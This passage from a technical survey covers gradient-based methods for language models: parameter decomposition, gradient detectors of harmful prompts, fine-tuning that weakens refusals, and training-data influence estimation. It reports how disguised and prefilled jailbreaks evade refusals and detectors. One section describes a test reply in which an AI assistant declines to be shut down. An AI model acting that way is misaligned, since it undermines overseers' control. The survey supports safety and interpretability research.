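Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced all three of these features in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They made each part the outer product of two vectors, which takes far less memory. They also dropped k and the gradient scores, describing the scores as "often poor approximations of ground-truth causal importance".

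In SPD, a small network learns to predict an importance g between 0 and 1 for every part on every input. The method then multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1, called a mask, and checks whether the model's output changes. A part with an importance of 1 is therefore left intact, while a part with an importance of 0 can be scaled by any number between 0 and 1, so the output should not depend on it. Training penalises both changes in the output and high importances, so a part gets a high importance only if reducing it would change the output.

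Gradients still train the importance predictor and the parts, but importance now means how the output responds to large changes made to many parts at once. Suppose one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing either one alone shifts it by 5. Random masks sometimes weaken one and not the other, which shows that both matter.

SPD recovered the parts of the five-input network at almost exactly the right size, and it succeeded on a three-layer network that APD could not handle. On the network with 50 neurons, SPD found that the whole output matrix acted as a single unit. APD had split that matrix into 100 parts, one for each function, which appears to have been a mistake.

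These results are weak evidence against gradients in particular, because the new method also changed many other things. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey themselves attribute the mistaken split to a bad choice of k.

### Decomposing a language model

The next version decomposed a whole language model, though a small one. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), developed mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire. Random masks may never hit on the combination of removals that breaks the model, so VPD also uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging masks. Its training objective penalises five things:

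- the leftover, which is whatever remains of each matrix after subtracting all its parts
- changes in the model's predictions under random masks
- changes in its predictions under the most damaging masks found
- the importance of every part on every token
- parts that are important on many tokens, which encourages the method to break up a part that does several jobs

The model had four layers and 67 million weights, of which about 28 million were outside the token embedding table. The researchers split its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into 38,912 parts. Only about 10,000 of these parts were ever important, and an average of 205 were important on any one token.

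Allowing VPD twice or four times as many parts did not increase the number it used. Larger dictionaries trained on activations, by contrast, tend to split a broad feature into ever narrower ones. VPD's parts must add up to the original weights, and the decomposition must hold up when parts are removed in any combination, so the method gains nothing from adding narrow parts.

Many parts had a recognisable role, such as responding to the word "it" or to verbs like "is" and "seems". Most parts in the query and key matrices, which determine where attention goes, spanned several attention heads. In one layer, two of these parts together accounted for much of the attention to recent tokens across the layer's heads, a behaviour that researchers usually attribute to single heads.

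### How much the parts leave out

If the decomposition is right, the important parts alone should behave like the full model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports the loss on new text when only those parts are used, and the share of its training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Parts in use | Loss | Share of training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
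| All parts at full strength, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82 |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27 |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12 |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8 |

A model with only its important parts predicts text no better than the original did about a tenth of the way through training, even though their final losses look close. The researchers note that a sparse autoencoder replacing just one layer of GPT-4 had scored 10% on the same measure, but the comparison is loose because GPT-4 is much larger.

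The adversarial test found more serious gaps. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging masks and 3.84 after 80 steps. After 320 steps it was 40.2, which means the predictions had collapsed. These masks weakened only parts that the method had rated as at least partly unimportant.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to survive every attack. Unused parts interfere with each other slightly, and an adversary can combine many small disturbances until they change the output, even when the decomposition is otherwise reasonable. The researchers haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

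### The princess and her crown

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the parts responsible, the researchers learned new importances for this one prediction, again with random and adversarial masks. The resulting circuit had 150 parts.

Its two strongest pathways make sense. In one, early feed-forward parts respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information that she is female to the next position. Removing the final part of this pathway from the full model changed the top prediction to "his". The other pathway responds to "lost" and favours pronouns that could follow the verb.

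The researchers then repeated the search without random or adversarial masks and found a circuit of only six parts, nearly all from the same two pathways. It gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did, and still chose "her" when "lady" replaced "princess". But when an adversary could partly restore the parts outside the circuit, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts were enough to produce "her" but did not suppress the parts that favour other words. The larger circuit was also incomplete, since the same kind of attack reduced its probability for "her" to 0.443.

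A circuit for closing brackets showed the same problem. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the output of the third layer's attention at the last position reduced this to 0.02. A similar removal from the second layer's attention cut the full model's probability to 0.015. But when the researchers switched off everything outside the circuit, that second removal left the circuit's probability at about 1. With adversarial masks, the circuit's probability fell to 0.021, close to the full model's.

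The misleading results came from actual ablations, so using ablation instead of a slope is not enough to measure causal importance. Edin and colleagues found the same problem with attention, where two positions held the same information and blocking one had little effect. The effect of an ablation can depend as much on which other parts are present as on the size of the change.

The circuits also rely on gradients. Masks select the parts of a circuit, and gradients determine the strength of the arrows between them. To calculate an arrow's strength, the researchers take the gradient of the later part's activation with respect to the earlier part's, then multiply it by the earlier part's activation and importance. They block the gradient from flowing through any other part so that only direct effects count. They warn that an arrow through saturated attention will usually be too weak. The arrows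 also give only the strength of each influence, which isn't enough to recompute the output.

### Editing and larger models

If a part does one job, a researcher should be able to change that job by editing the part by hand. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a part that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and rewrote its output so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but LoRA fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. With ten examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the hand edit near the emoticons and more elsewhere. The researchers chose this task because the model had a few parts devoted to emoticons, so other behaviours may be harder to edit.

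The decomposed model is also tiny. Llama 3.1 8B, which many of the safety studies used, has about 120 times as many weights. Merullo and colleagues could apply K-FAC to a model of nearly that size because it needs only averages from ordinary forward and backward passes. VPD has to train the parts along with a second transformer, which uses the model's activations from every layer to predict how important each part is at each token, and it has to search repeatedly for damaging masks. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need a better predictor, a better search and more efficient code.

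Decomposing only the weights that matter for a chosen set of texts, or only the change that fine-tuning made, might take much less compute. The researchers also propose writing the gradient of a training step as a combination of parts whose roles they already know. That could show which existing abilities the step would strengthen or weaken, but they have not yet tested it and leave that for future work.

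## Using gradients to flag harmful prompts and risky training examples

A detector can use gradients to flag harmful prompts if training the model to answer "Sure" would change the weights in one recognisable way for harmful prompts and in another for harmless ones. It doesn't have to isolate the weights that make the model refuse. Developers can also compare gradients to find fine-tuning examples that would weaken refusals.

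### GradSafe, slice by slice

GradSafe (Xie et al., 2024) requires a safety-trained model's weights and four reference prompts. Two are harmful requests, one for fake news about China and the other, inside a jailbreak template, for a pornographic story. The other two are harmless requests for a cake recipe and a story about pets.

GradSafe starts with two harmful and two harmless prompts. It pairs each prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss on that reply. It then splits the gradient of every weight matrix into rows and columns, which gives about 2.5 million slices for Llama 2 7B chat. For each slice, it averages the gradients of the two harmful prompts to get a reference, and measures the cosine similarity between that reference and each prompt's gradient. It keeps the slices where the average similarity for the harmful prompts exceeds the average for the harmless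 ones by more than 1.

Xie and colleagues illustrate this with three slices:

| Prompt | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Harmful B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Harmless C | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Harmless D | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Gap | −0.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

Only the third slice passes. Its harmful prompts average 0.85 and its harmless ones −0.25, a gap of 1.10. Cosine similarity never exceeds 1, so the gap can exceed 1 only if the harmless average is negative. On the slices that pass, training the model to say "Sure" would therefore push the weights one way for the harmful reference prompts and roughly the opposite way for the harmless ones. In Llama 2, about 12% of the rows and 3.5% of the columns pass, for a total of about 200,000 slices.

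To classify a new prompt, GradSafe pairs it with the response "Sure", computes the loss gradient, and averages that gradient's similarity to the reference over the kept slices. It flags the prompt as harmful if the average is above 0.25.

Xie and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags. The area summarises both over all thresholds, and a perfect detector scores 1. On ToxicChat, GradSafe scored 0.755 and Llama Guard 0.635. On XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, GradSafe scored 0.936 and Llama Guard 0.889. GradSafe used only four prompts to achieve this, whereas Llama Guard's developers had fine-tuned it on roughly 10,000 examples.

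Gradients also worked better for detecting unsafe prompts than the model's own answers. On ToxicChat, GradSafe had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.71, compared with 0.37 when the researchers asked the same Llama 2 model whether each prompt was safe.

GradSafe's performance depends on the choice of harmful reference prompts, though. With two drawn at random from a pool of ten, the area on XSTest averaged 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.042, so an unlucky draw could put GradSafe below Llama Guard. Using all ten raised the area to 0.932. Changing the harmless prompts made almost no difference.

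### SafeQuant and disguised prompts

*SafeQuant* (Padakandla, Babar and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reference prompts with a trained classifier. It also uses the gradient for "Sure", but only from the last five layers. For each neuron, it marks the 200 connections with the largest gradients as 1 and all the others as 0. It then splits the resulting table into 16 vertical strips and uses clustering to summarise the rows of each strip by 20 typical ones. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, learns from the result to separate harmful from harmless prompts.

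The table gives F1 scores for Llama 2 7B in the first two rows and Llama 3 8B in the last two. For the middle column, the researchers kept the gradient values of connections picked at random.

| Prompts | GradSafe | Random connections | SafeQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| XSTest | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| WordGame | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

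WordGame prompts disguise a harmful request by replacing its incriminating words with innocent ones. The researchers also wrote harmless prompts using the same template, so the two kinds look much alike. GradSafe flagged only 14% of the harmful prompts.

The comparison favoured SafeQuant, which was trained on hundreds of WordGame and WildJailbreak prompts, while GradSafe used four prompts of other kinds. On WildJailbreak, random connections did almost as well as the largest ones, so most of the improvement there probably came from training a classifier at all. SafeQuant did generalise to new subjects. When the researchers left one category of harm, such as malware, out of the WordGame training data, accuracy on that category was between 86% and 97%, although the training data still contained prompts disguised in the same way.

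GradSafe performed poorly in broader tests too. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of guardrails on Llama 3 8B, found that GradSafe let through an average of 64% of jailbreak prompts across nine kinds of attack. It stopped nearly all prompts from AutoDAN, an automated method, but let through 92% of a set written in Bengali.

GradSafe had even less effect on how often attacks succeeded. The success rate was 22.4% with GradSafe and 23.7% with no guardrail. GradSafe blocked over a third of the jailbreak prompts, so most of those it blocked must have been ones the model would have refused anyway. This is to be expected, because GradSafe looks for conflict between "Sure" and the model's safety training, and a prompt disguised well enough to get past that training may produce little conflict. Some of the drop in GradSafe's performance could also come from the change of model, since Xie and colleagues had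 tuned it on Llama 2 and warned that results might vary.

Gradient checks are also slow, and they need extra memory because a backward pass uses stored activations. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured 3.2 seconds and about 50 GB of extra memory per GradSafe check. The paper's own method asks the model to grade the prompt from 0 to 100 and reads the logits of the numbers, which took 0.8 seconds and 0.6 GB. It let through 2.5% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 63% for GradSafe, on many of the same prompts that *SoK* used. In a system that runs models on encrypted text, *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reported about 110 GiB of extra memory for GradSafe and about 5 GiB for a detector that reads activations, though GradSafe could run alongside the main model there without delaying the reply.

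### Do the slices hold safety behaviour?

Xie and colleagues call the weights in the kept slices "safety-critical parameters". Their experiments link the signal to safety training. The area on XSTest for the version of Llama 2 without that training fell from 0.936 to 0.574, not far above the 0.44 expected from random scores. The result also depends on the target. Replacing "Sure" with "I'm sorry" gave 0.914, but replacing it with "I", which could begin either an answer or a refusal, gave only 0.687.

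None of this shows that refusals depend on those particular weights. Comparing whole gradients, without selecting slices, gave an area of 0.633 on ToxicChat, level with Llama Guard. The signal is therefore spread through much of the model, and choosing slices mainly reduces the noise. SafeQuant's success with random connections also suggests that the signal is widespread. The GradSafe experiments did not test dependence directly by removing the kept slices and checking whether the model still refuses. In Wei and colleagues' tests, attention heads could contain information about harmfulness without refusals depending on them.

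The outer-product formula suggests a simpler explanation of the kept slices. In the last feed-forward block, the gradient for a one-word target is a single outer product, so row i is the input entry x[i] times the error signal. Two prompts with the same target are likely to have similar error signals there. If so, the similarity between their gradients on row i is close to 1 when x[i] has the same sign for both prompts and close to −1 when the signs differ. A kept row in this block may therefore only mark an activation that is positive for harmful prompts and negative for harmless ones, or the reverse. Such a row reacts to harmfulness, but its weights need not contribute to refusal. In earlier layers, several tokens contribute to each row, so the argument is only approximate.

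### When a training step weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when every example is harmless. The dot-product rule for two texts shows how. Let the safety loss be the model's loss on refusals to harmful requests. For a training step on the task with learning rate η, the rule gives:

change in safety loss ≈ −η × (task gradient · safety gradient)

When the dot product of the task and safety gradients is negative, a training step on the task weakens refusals. For example, if the task gradient is (3, 1) and the safety gradient is (−1, 2), their dot product is −3 + 2 = −1, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the safety loss by about 0.1.

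One defence, SafeGrad, removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with the safety gradient before taking the step. In this example, that part is −1/5 of the safety gradient, and subtracting it leaves (2.8, 1.4). The dot product with the safety gradient is now −2.8 + 2.8 = 0. The step still helps the task almost as much, with a predicted fall in task loss of 0.98 instead of 1.

This only removes the first-order effect. When a model refuses with near certainty, its safety gradient is almost zero, so the formula predicts almost no damage from any task. The damage then depends on curvature, and doubling the length of an example's gradient in a given direction quadruples the damage. This is some reason to look at the length of an example's gradient, regardless of its direction.

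### Long gradients and short answers

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues tested this idea in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (April 2026). They took Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions with answers, and measured the length of each example's gradient. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples chosen in different ways. The table gives the attack success rate (%) after fine-tuning.

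| Examples used | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Longest gradients | 18.4 | 15.1 |
| Random | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Closest to the median | 5.8 | 4.9 |

Bach and colleagues turned this into a filter. In each batch, it drops examples with an unusually high or low loss, then keeps for training the 20% of the batch whose gradient lengths are closest to the median. They fine-tuned three models in four successive stages, on Dolly, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, and averaged the percentage of attacks that succeeded across the stages.

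| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random selection | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Median gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| Shortest gradients | 8.4 | 13.3 | 3.0 |

O-LoRA, the strongest competing method, learns each new task in directions perpendicular to those of earlier tasks. Choosing examples with the shortest gradients preserved refusals best, but task accuracy was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than when choosing those with median gradients. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the median filter raised average task accuracy by about 2 points on Qwen2.5 and 4 on Qwen3, and left it unchanged on Llama.

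The attack rates vary a lot between training stages (the 18.3% for Llama has a standard deviation of 17.3), so the filter's narrow lead over O-LoRA on Qwen3 is weak evidence that it works better. On HarmBench, the filter reduced Llama's rate from 27.8% to 5.0%, compared with 10.0% for O-LoRA. The filter adds 51% to the computation.

The examples with the longest gradients turned out to be unremarkable in content. When Bach and colleagues examined 10,000 of them in three groups, the main difference was in the answers:

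| Gradient group | Average length of gradient | Average loss | Tokens in answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.35 | 1.67 | 201.7 |
| Median | 3.89 | 2.33 | 54.6 |
| Long | 16.77 | 5.23 | 11.5 |

Many of the examples with long gradients were classification tasks or questions with a brief factual answer. The models had learned to reply at length, so they assigned low probability to short answers. Averaging probably contributes too. If the gradients of different tokens pointed in unrelated directions, averaging over 202 tokens instead of 11.5 would shorten the result by a factor of about four, which is a good part of the twelvefold difference between the groups. Filtering by answer length alone would require no gradients, and comparing that filter with the gradient-based one would show how much the gradient adds.

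Bach and colleagues instead attribute this to long gradients pulling the model back towards its state before safety training. Consistent with this, both models' predictions were closer to those of the original pretrained model after training on the long-gradient examples than after training on the median ones.

The evidence from the weights is much weaker. The researchers compared each example's gradient with the direction from the safety-trained weights back to the pretrained ones, using only the 1,000 weights that had changed most in each part of the network. In the last layer's value matrices of a Qwen2.5 model, the cosine similarity was 0.119 for long gradients and 0.104 for median ones. As the paper defines these quantities, the positive sign also contradicts the theory, because training subtracts the gradient and would therefore move the weights away from their pretrained values.

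Clipping, which caps the length of a gradient, also helped little, reducing the attack success rate on Qwen2.5 only from 36.7% to 31.2%. Bach and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the examples and not just in the size of the steps. However, clipping is usually applied to the combined gradient of a whole batch and doesn't change its direction, so an example with a very long gradient still dominates its batch.

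### The first few tokens

Short answers may also be risky because of where safety training has its effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that it changes a model's predictions mainly for the first few tokens of a reply. The model learns to open with a refusal, and the rest of the reply follows from that opening. If an attacker supplies the opening of a harmful answer instead, the model tends to continue it. A summary of the work, *ICLR 2025 Outstanding Paper*, reports that attack success rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied opening grew to 40 tokens.

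Fine-tuning on harmful answers shows the same pattern in reverse. The loss, the length of the gradient and the change in the model's predictions are concentrated in the first few tokens. The three-token example, where the slope at the logit for "Sure" is −0.8, shows why. After "Sure", the next words of a harmful answer may each have a probability of 0.9, which makes their slopes only −0.1. Nearly all of the change to the weights therefore comes from the point where the model either starts to answer or refuses.

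*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) applies similar reasoning to safety training. Even a model without this training will usually continue a refusal once it has begun, so the later words of a refusal produce small gradients and change the model little. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* also argues that gradients shrink at later positions, so training leaves the model's preferences there largely unchanged.

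This could help explain the results on Dolly. If the loss is a plain average over tokens, the first three tokens of an 11.5-token answer get 26% of the weight, while the first three of a 202-token answer get 1.5%. Training on short answers therefore changes the opening of the reply far more, even when the subject is harmless. Nobody has separated this effect from the effect of gradient length.

It also suggests what to protect during fine-tuning. Qi, Panda and colleagues designed a loss that limits changes to the model's predictions at the early positions. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) instead constrains 50 tokens from the vocabulary, the ones whose probabilities on harmful questions differ most between a safety-trained model and the same model without safety training.

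### Is this ordinary forgetting?

Neural networks often lose an old skill while learning a new one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. An essay from 2026 argues that the erosion of safety is an example of this. On this view, refusing is a learned behaviour like any other, and it fades because the new task's gradient changes weights that refusing relied on. If so, methods that reduce forgetting should also protect refusals, and vice versa.

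The essay's evidence comes from a toy model. A small transformer was trained on an ordinary skill and a refusal behaviour, then on an unrelated task in three separate runs. Accuracy on the ordinary skill fell below 90% within 20 steps. The refusals lasted much longer, failing after 210, 300 and 2,000 steps. In all three runs, though, the gap between the logits for refusing and complying had been shrinking smoothly before the refusals failed.

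A monitor that tracked gradients and activations raised an alarm at step 60, well before the refusals failed but too late for the ordinary skill. The monitor also gave two false alarms in a gentler version of the test, where the gap shrank by about a third but the refusals held. The refusal behaviour's gradient was tiny at the time, about 0.0002 in length compared with 0.06 for the skill. A small safety gradient therefore did not guarantee that refusals would last, though it was associated with slower erosion.

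This model lost its refusals more slowly than it lost the skill, whereas large models can stop refusing after training on a few dozen examples. A hand-built refusal in a small transformer may have little in common with a large model's refusal that depends on the first few tokens of a reply.

The results from larger models are mixed. On Qwen3, the median-gradient filter lowered the attack success rate and cut the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks from 18.5 points to 4.3. On Llama, it more than halved the attack success rate, but ordinary fine-tuning had weakened only refusals and caused no forgetting of earlier tasks for the filter to reduce.

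Elastic weight consolidation, a standard method for reducing forgetting, halved the attack success rate on Qwen2.5 but barely changed it on Llama. Bach and colleagues point out that the method is designed to protect the weights that matter for tasks, not for safety. A fairer test would compute its importance scores on refusals. However, freezing the weights that mattered most for refusals did not keep Llama 2 safe when it was fine-tuned on 50 ordinary examples.

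## Estimating the influence of training examples

A researcher who finds a model misbehaving usually wants to know which training examples led to the behaviour. One way to define an example's influence is by how differently the model would behave if it had trained without that example. Measuring this directly requires retraining the model with the example left out. Doing so for each of a million examples would take a million more training runs, so researchers estimate the influence from gradients.

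### The influence formula

Suppose training has found the weights with the lowest average loss over N examples. The average slope is then zero for every weight. Now let one example count slightly more, by an amount ε. Its gradient g no longer cancels against the others, so the minimum moves. If the weights move by Δ, the slopes of the original average loss change by HΔ, where H is the Hessian. The slopes are zero again when

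HΔ + εg = 0, so Δ = −ε H⁻¹g

Multiplying by the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ divides the gradient by the curvature in each direction.

Next, let b be the gradient of the loss on a text that shows the behaviour. To first order, this loss changes by b · Δ, so for each unit of ε it falls by

influence score = bᵀH⁻¹g

A positive score means the example made the behaviour more likely. Each example already counts for 1/N of the average, so setting ε to −1/N removes it. The predicted rise in the behaviour's loss from removing it is the score divided by N.

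Take a model with two weights, a behaviour gradient of (1, 1), and curvatures of 10 for one weight and 1 for the other.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Plain dot product with the behaviour gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Influence score | 0.2 | 1 |

The plain dot product ranks A higher, but dividing by the curvature reverses the order. A has the longer gradient, but that gradient acts on a weight where any movement quickly raises the loss on the other examples, so leaving out A barely shifts the minimum. With 1,000 training examples, leaving out A would raise the behaviour's loss by about 0.0002, and leaving out B by about 0.001.

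### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes a single best set of weights, that training has reached it, and that the change is small. The first two assumptions fail for large models. Many different sets of weights fit the data equally well, so the curvature is zero in some directions and H has no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and at that point some curvatures can be negative, which would reverse the sign of an example's effect.

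Researchers usually address this by replacing H with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and adding a constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. The choice of λ can change the ranking. In the example above, A's score becomes 2/(10 + λ) and B's becomes 1/(1 + λ), so B ranks higher when λ is below 8 and A ranks higher when it is above 8. When λ is very large, the formula ranks examples as the plain dot product does.

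*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) argues that the damped formula estimates a different quantity from the one originally intended. It estimates the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which describes how the finished model's weights would move if they were trained to lower the loss on one example, with penalties for changing the weights or the outputs on the training data. Because the PBRF only covers changes close to the finished model, it can't show whether an example helped a circuit form early in training.

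### A cheaper inverse

H is too large to store, let alone invert. The multiplications take less compute if H⁻¹b is computed once for each behaviour and its dot product is then taken with the gradient of every example. The older method for computing H⁻¹b, LiSSA, often needs thousands of steps, each taking at least as much compute as a gradient, and has to start again for every behaviour.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, replaced LiSSA with EK-FAC, a corrected form of K-FAC. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one directly, as an average squared gradient. In the earlier one-weight example, where K-FAC gave 1.25 instead of 0.5, EK-FAC would give 0.5. Once the directions and curvatures are known, applying the inverse takes a few matrix multiplications and a division. However, the method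 needs a lot of memory. For a matrix that expands its input fourfold, the extra tables take up 5.25 times as much space as the matrix.

The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, compared the estimates with the PBRF on small networks and on a language model with 810 million weights. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA and better than the plain dot product, and it was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA when there were several behaviours to explain. They did not compare the estimates with retraining, which would have taken too much compute.

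They also applied EK-FAC only to the feed-forward matrices. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested this shortcut on a language model with about 1.6 million feed-forward and attention weights. Leaving out the attention weights lowered EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523. The attention weights made up 25% of the weights analysed but accounted for only 14.5% of the total influence.

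### Searching the training data

The other large computation is the gradients of the training examples. For a whole pretraining corpus, this takes about as much compute as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat it for every behaviour.

Grosse and colleagues tried two ways around this. First, they filtered the corpus by word overlap and computed gradients for only the 10,000 best matches. This takes little computation, but it misses influential examples that use different words. Second, they scored many behaviours in a single pass through the data, which requires keeping all the behaviours' gradients in memory. A short text's gradient has low rank, so it compresses well. Dividing by the curvature removes this low-rank structure, but a rank-32 approximation still gave almost the same scores, so they could score hundreds of behaviours in one pass.

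A third approach is to compress the training gradients and store them for later searches. Random projection multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which produces a much shorter vector and roughly preserves dot products between gradients. A full gradient for a model with 1.2 billion weights takes up 4.7 gigabytes, while a projection to 4,096 numbers takes up 16 kilobytes.

TrackStar, which Google researchers introduced in 2024, uses random projection to search more than 160 billion tokens of an 8-billion-weight model's pretraining text without filtering the text first. It also rescales the gradients using statistics from the optimizer, corrects for curvature, and divides each vector by its length so that examples with large gradients don't rank highest for every query.

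The researchers tested TrackStar on factual statements. It was better than BM25, a standard search formula based on word overlap, at finding passages that changed the model's prediction when the model trained on them, but worse at finding passages that stated the fact. A passage can make an answer more likely without containing it, for example by making a name more familiar. The two kinds of passage overlapped more as models grew and trained for longer.

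Bergson, an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI, lets other researchers build and search gradient stores of this kind.

Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, asked whether it is better to keep the full gradients of a few well-chosen weight matrices. They took 988 fine-tuning examples for a model with 1.2 billion weights and had another model paraphrase each one. They then tested whether each paraphrase's gradient was closer to the original's gradient than to the gradients of four similar examples. In a harder version, the model wrote its own answer to the paraphrased prompt.

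| Gradient used | Paraphrased answer (%) | Model's own answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20 | 20 |
| All weights | 99.3 | 21.8 |
| Best selection of matrices | 99.8 | about 36 |

Selecting matrices took about 4 hours of computation, while projection took more than 900 and would have taken at least 300 even if the researchers could have stored the full gradients. Projections at 1% of the original size reproduced the full gradient's similarities almost perfectly on the paraphrases. But the full gradient was hardly better than guessing on the harder test, so reproducing it was little use there.

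The selection procedure picked matrices by the same accuracy that the comparison reports, so the comparison favours that procedure. Matching a paraphrase to its source is also only a minimum requirement for an influence estimate, because the original example may have had little effect on the model's answer.

### What shaped a plea not to be shut down

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC and these shortcuts to study models with up to 52 billion weights, while the largest models in earlier influence studies had about 300 million.

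One test text was a reply in which an AI assistant declines to be shut down and says it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For the 810-million-weight model, the 20 most influential passages shared phrases with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. They included news about a government that had no right to "continue existing". For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal asks why its crew has to leave. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert.

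Larger models showed this kind of abstract similarity in programming, mathematics and other languages too. Influence was spread over many passages, which suggests that the models were not repeating a few memorised texts. On average, influence was also spread fairly evenly over the layers, with the most abstract connections in the middle layers.

The models were surprisingly sensitive to word order. A passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. If the prompt asks for the first president of the United States, a passage that names George Washington before calling him the first president should have little influence.

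These results describe models before fine-tuning, so they suggest where the material for such a reply came from, but not why the fine-tuned assistant gave that reply. The researchers also searched only part of the training data, so they probably missed some passages that were more influential than the ones they found.

### Following the training run

Developers who save checkpoints can look at the training run itself. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up the plain dot products along the way:

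TracIn score = sum over checkpoints of learning rate × (behaviour gradient · example gradient)

This method needs no Hessian and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. However, it measures only each example's immediate effect and doesn't account for how later training changed that effect.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, which starts at 0, and the behaviour to explain is the final value of w. The learning rate is 0.5. The first training step uses example C, with loss ½(w − 1)², and moves w to 0.5. The second uses example D, with loss ½(w − 3)², and moves w to 1.75. Adding up the immediate effects credits C with 0.5 and D with 1.25. But if the developer had left out C, the step on D would have moved w from 0 to 1.5. Leaving out C lowers the final value by only 0.25, because the step on D halved C's effect.

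MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gets the right answer by treating the whole training run as one long calculation. Let s be how much C counts in its training step. The final weight is then 1.5 + 0.25s, and its slope with respect to s is 0.25. For a real model, MAGIC computes such slopes for every example at once by backpropagating from the final behaviour through every training step. Under plain gradient descent, each later step multiplies the effect of an earlier one by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the curvature in that direction. Backpropagation includes these factors automatically.

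Ilyas and Engstrom report that MAGIC's predictions closely match the results of retraining a model without some of its data, while earlier methods' predictions often correlate only weakly with those results. MAGIC requires the original data, its order and an exactly reproducible training run. Its backward sweep also uses the weights from every training step, which have to be recomputed from saved checkpoints, and each new behaviour requires another sweep. The scores are still slopes, so they may not accurately predict the effect of removing a large share of the data.

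### Further training as the yardstick

Outsiders usually have only the finished model. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that researchers in this position cannot determine an example's past contribution and should instead measure how sensitive the finished model is to the example. Their reference method is to train the model further, once with all the data and once without the example, and compare the results. They repeat this with different random orderings of the data and average the differences.

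Under this view, the plain dot product and the influence formula approximate different amounts of further training. The two-weight example shows how. If the model starts at its minimum and trains further with a learning rate of 0.01, letting an example count slightly more changes the behaviour's loss by the following amounts per unit of ε:

| Further steps | Fall due to example A | Fall due to example B |
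|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 1.00 |

After one step, A has twice the effect of B, as the dot product predicts. B overtakes A at step 19, and with unlimited training the effects equal the influence scores.

Wei, Padhi and colleagues tested eight gradient methods on four numerical tables, one set of images and one set of film-review sentences. For each method, they measured the cosine similarity between its scores and the effects of further training. The dot product was usually among the most accurate methods at first but got worse as training continued, as the theory predicts. The influence-function methods were steadier but never matched the dot product at its best. DataInf, an approximation to the influence formula that takes less compute, gave nearly the same scores as the dot product.

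All the methods did much worse on the image and text datasets than on the tables. The researchers suggest that on those two datasets the scores may not resemble the effects of further training at all. Part of the problem is noise in the further-training results used for comparison, since averaging them over more random orderings improved the agreement. Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 orderings.

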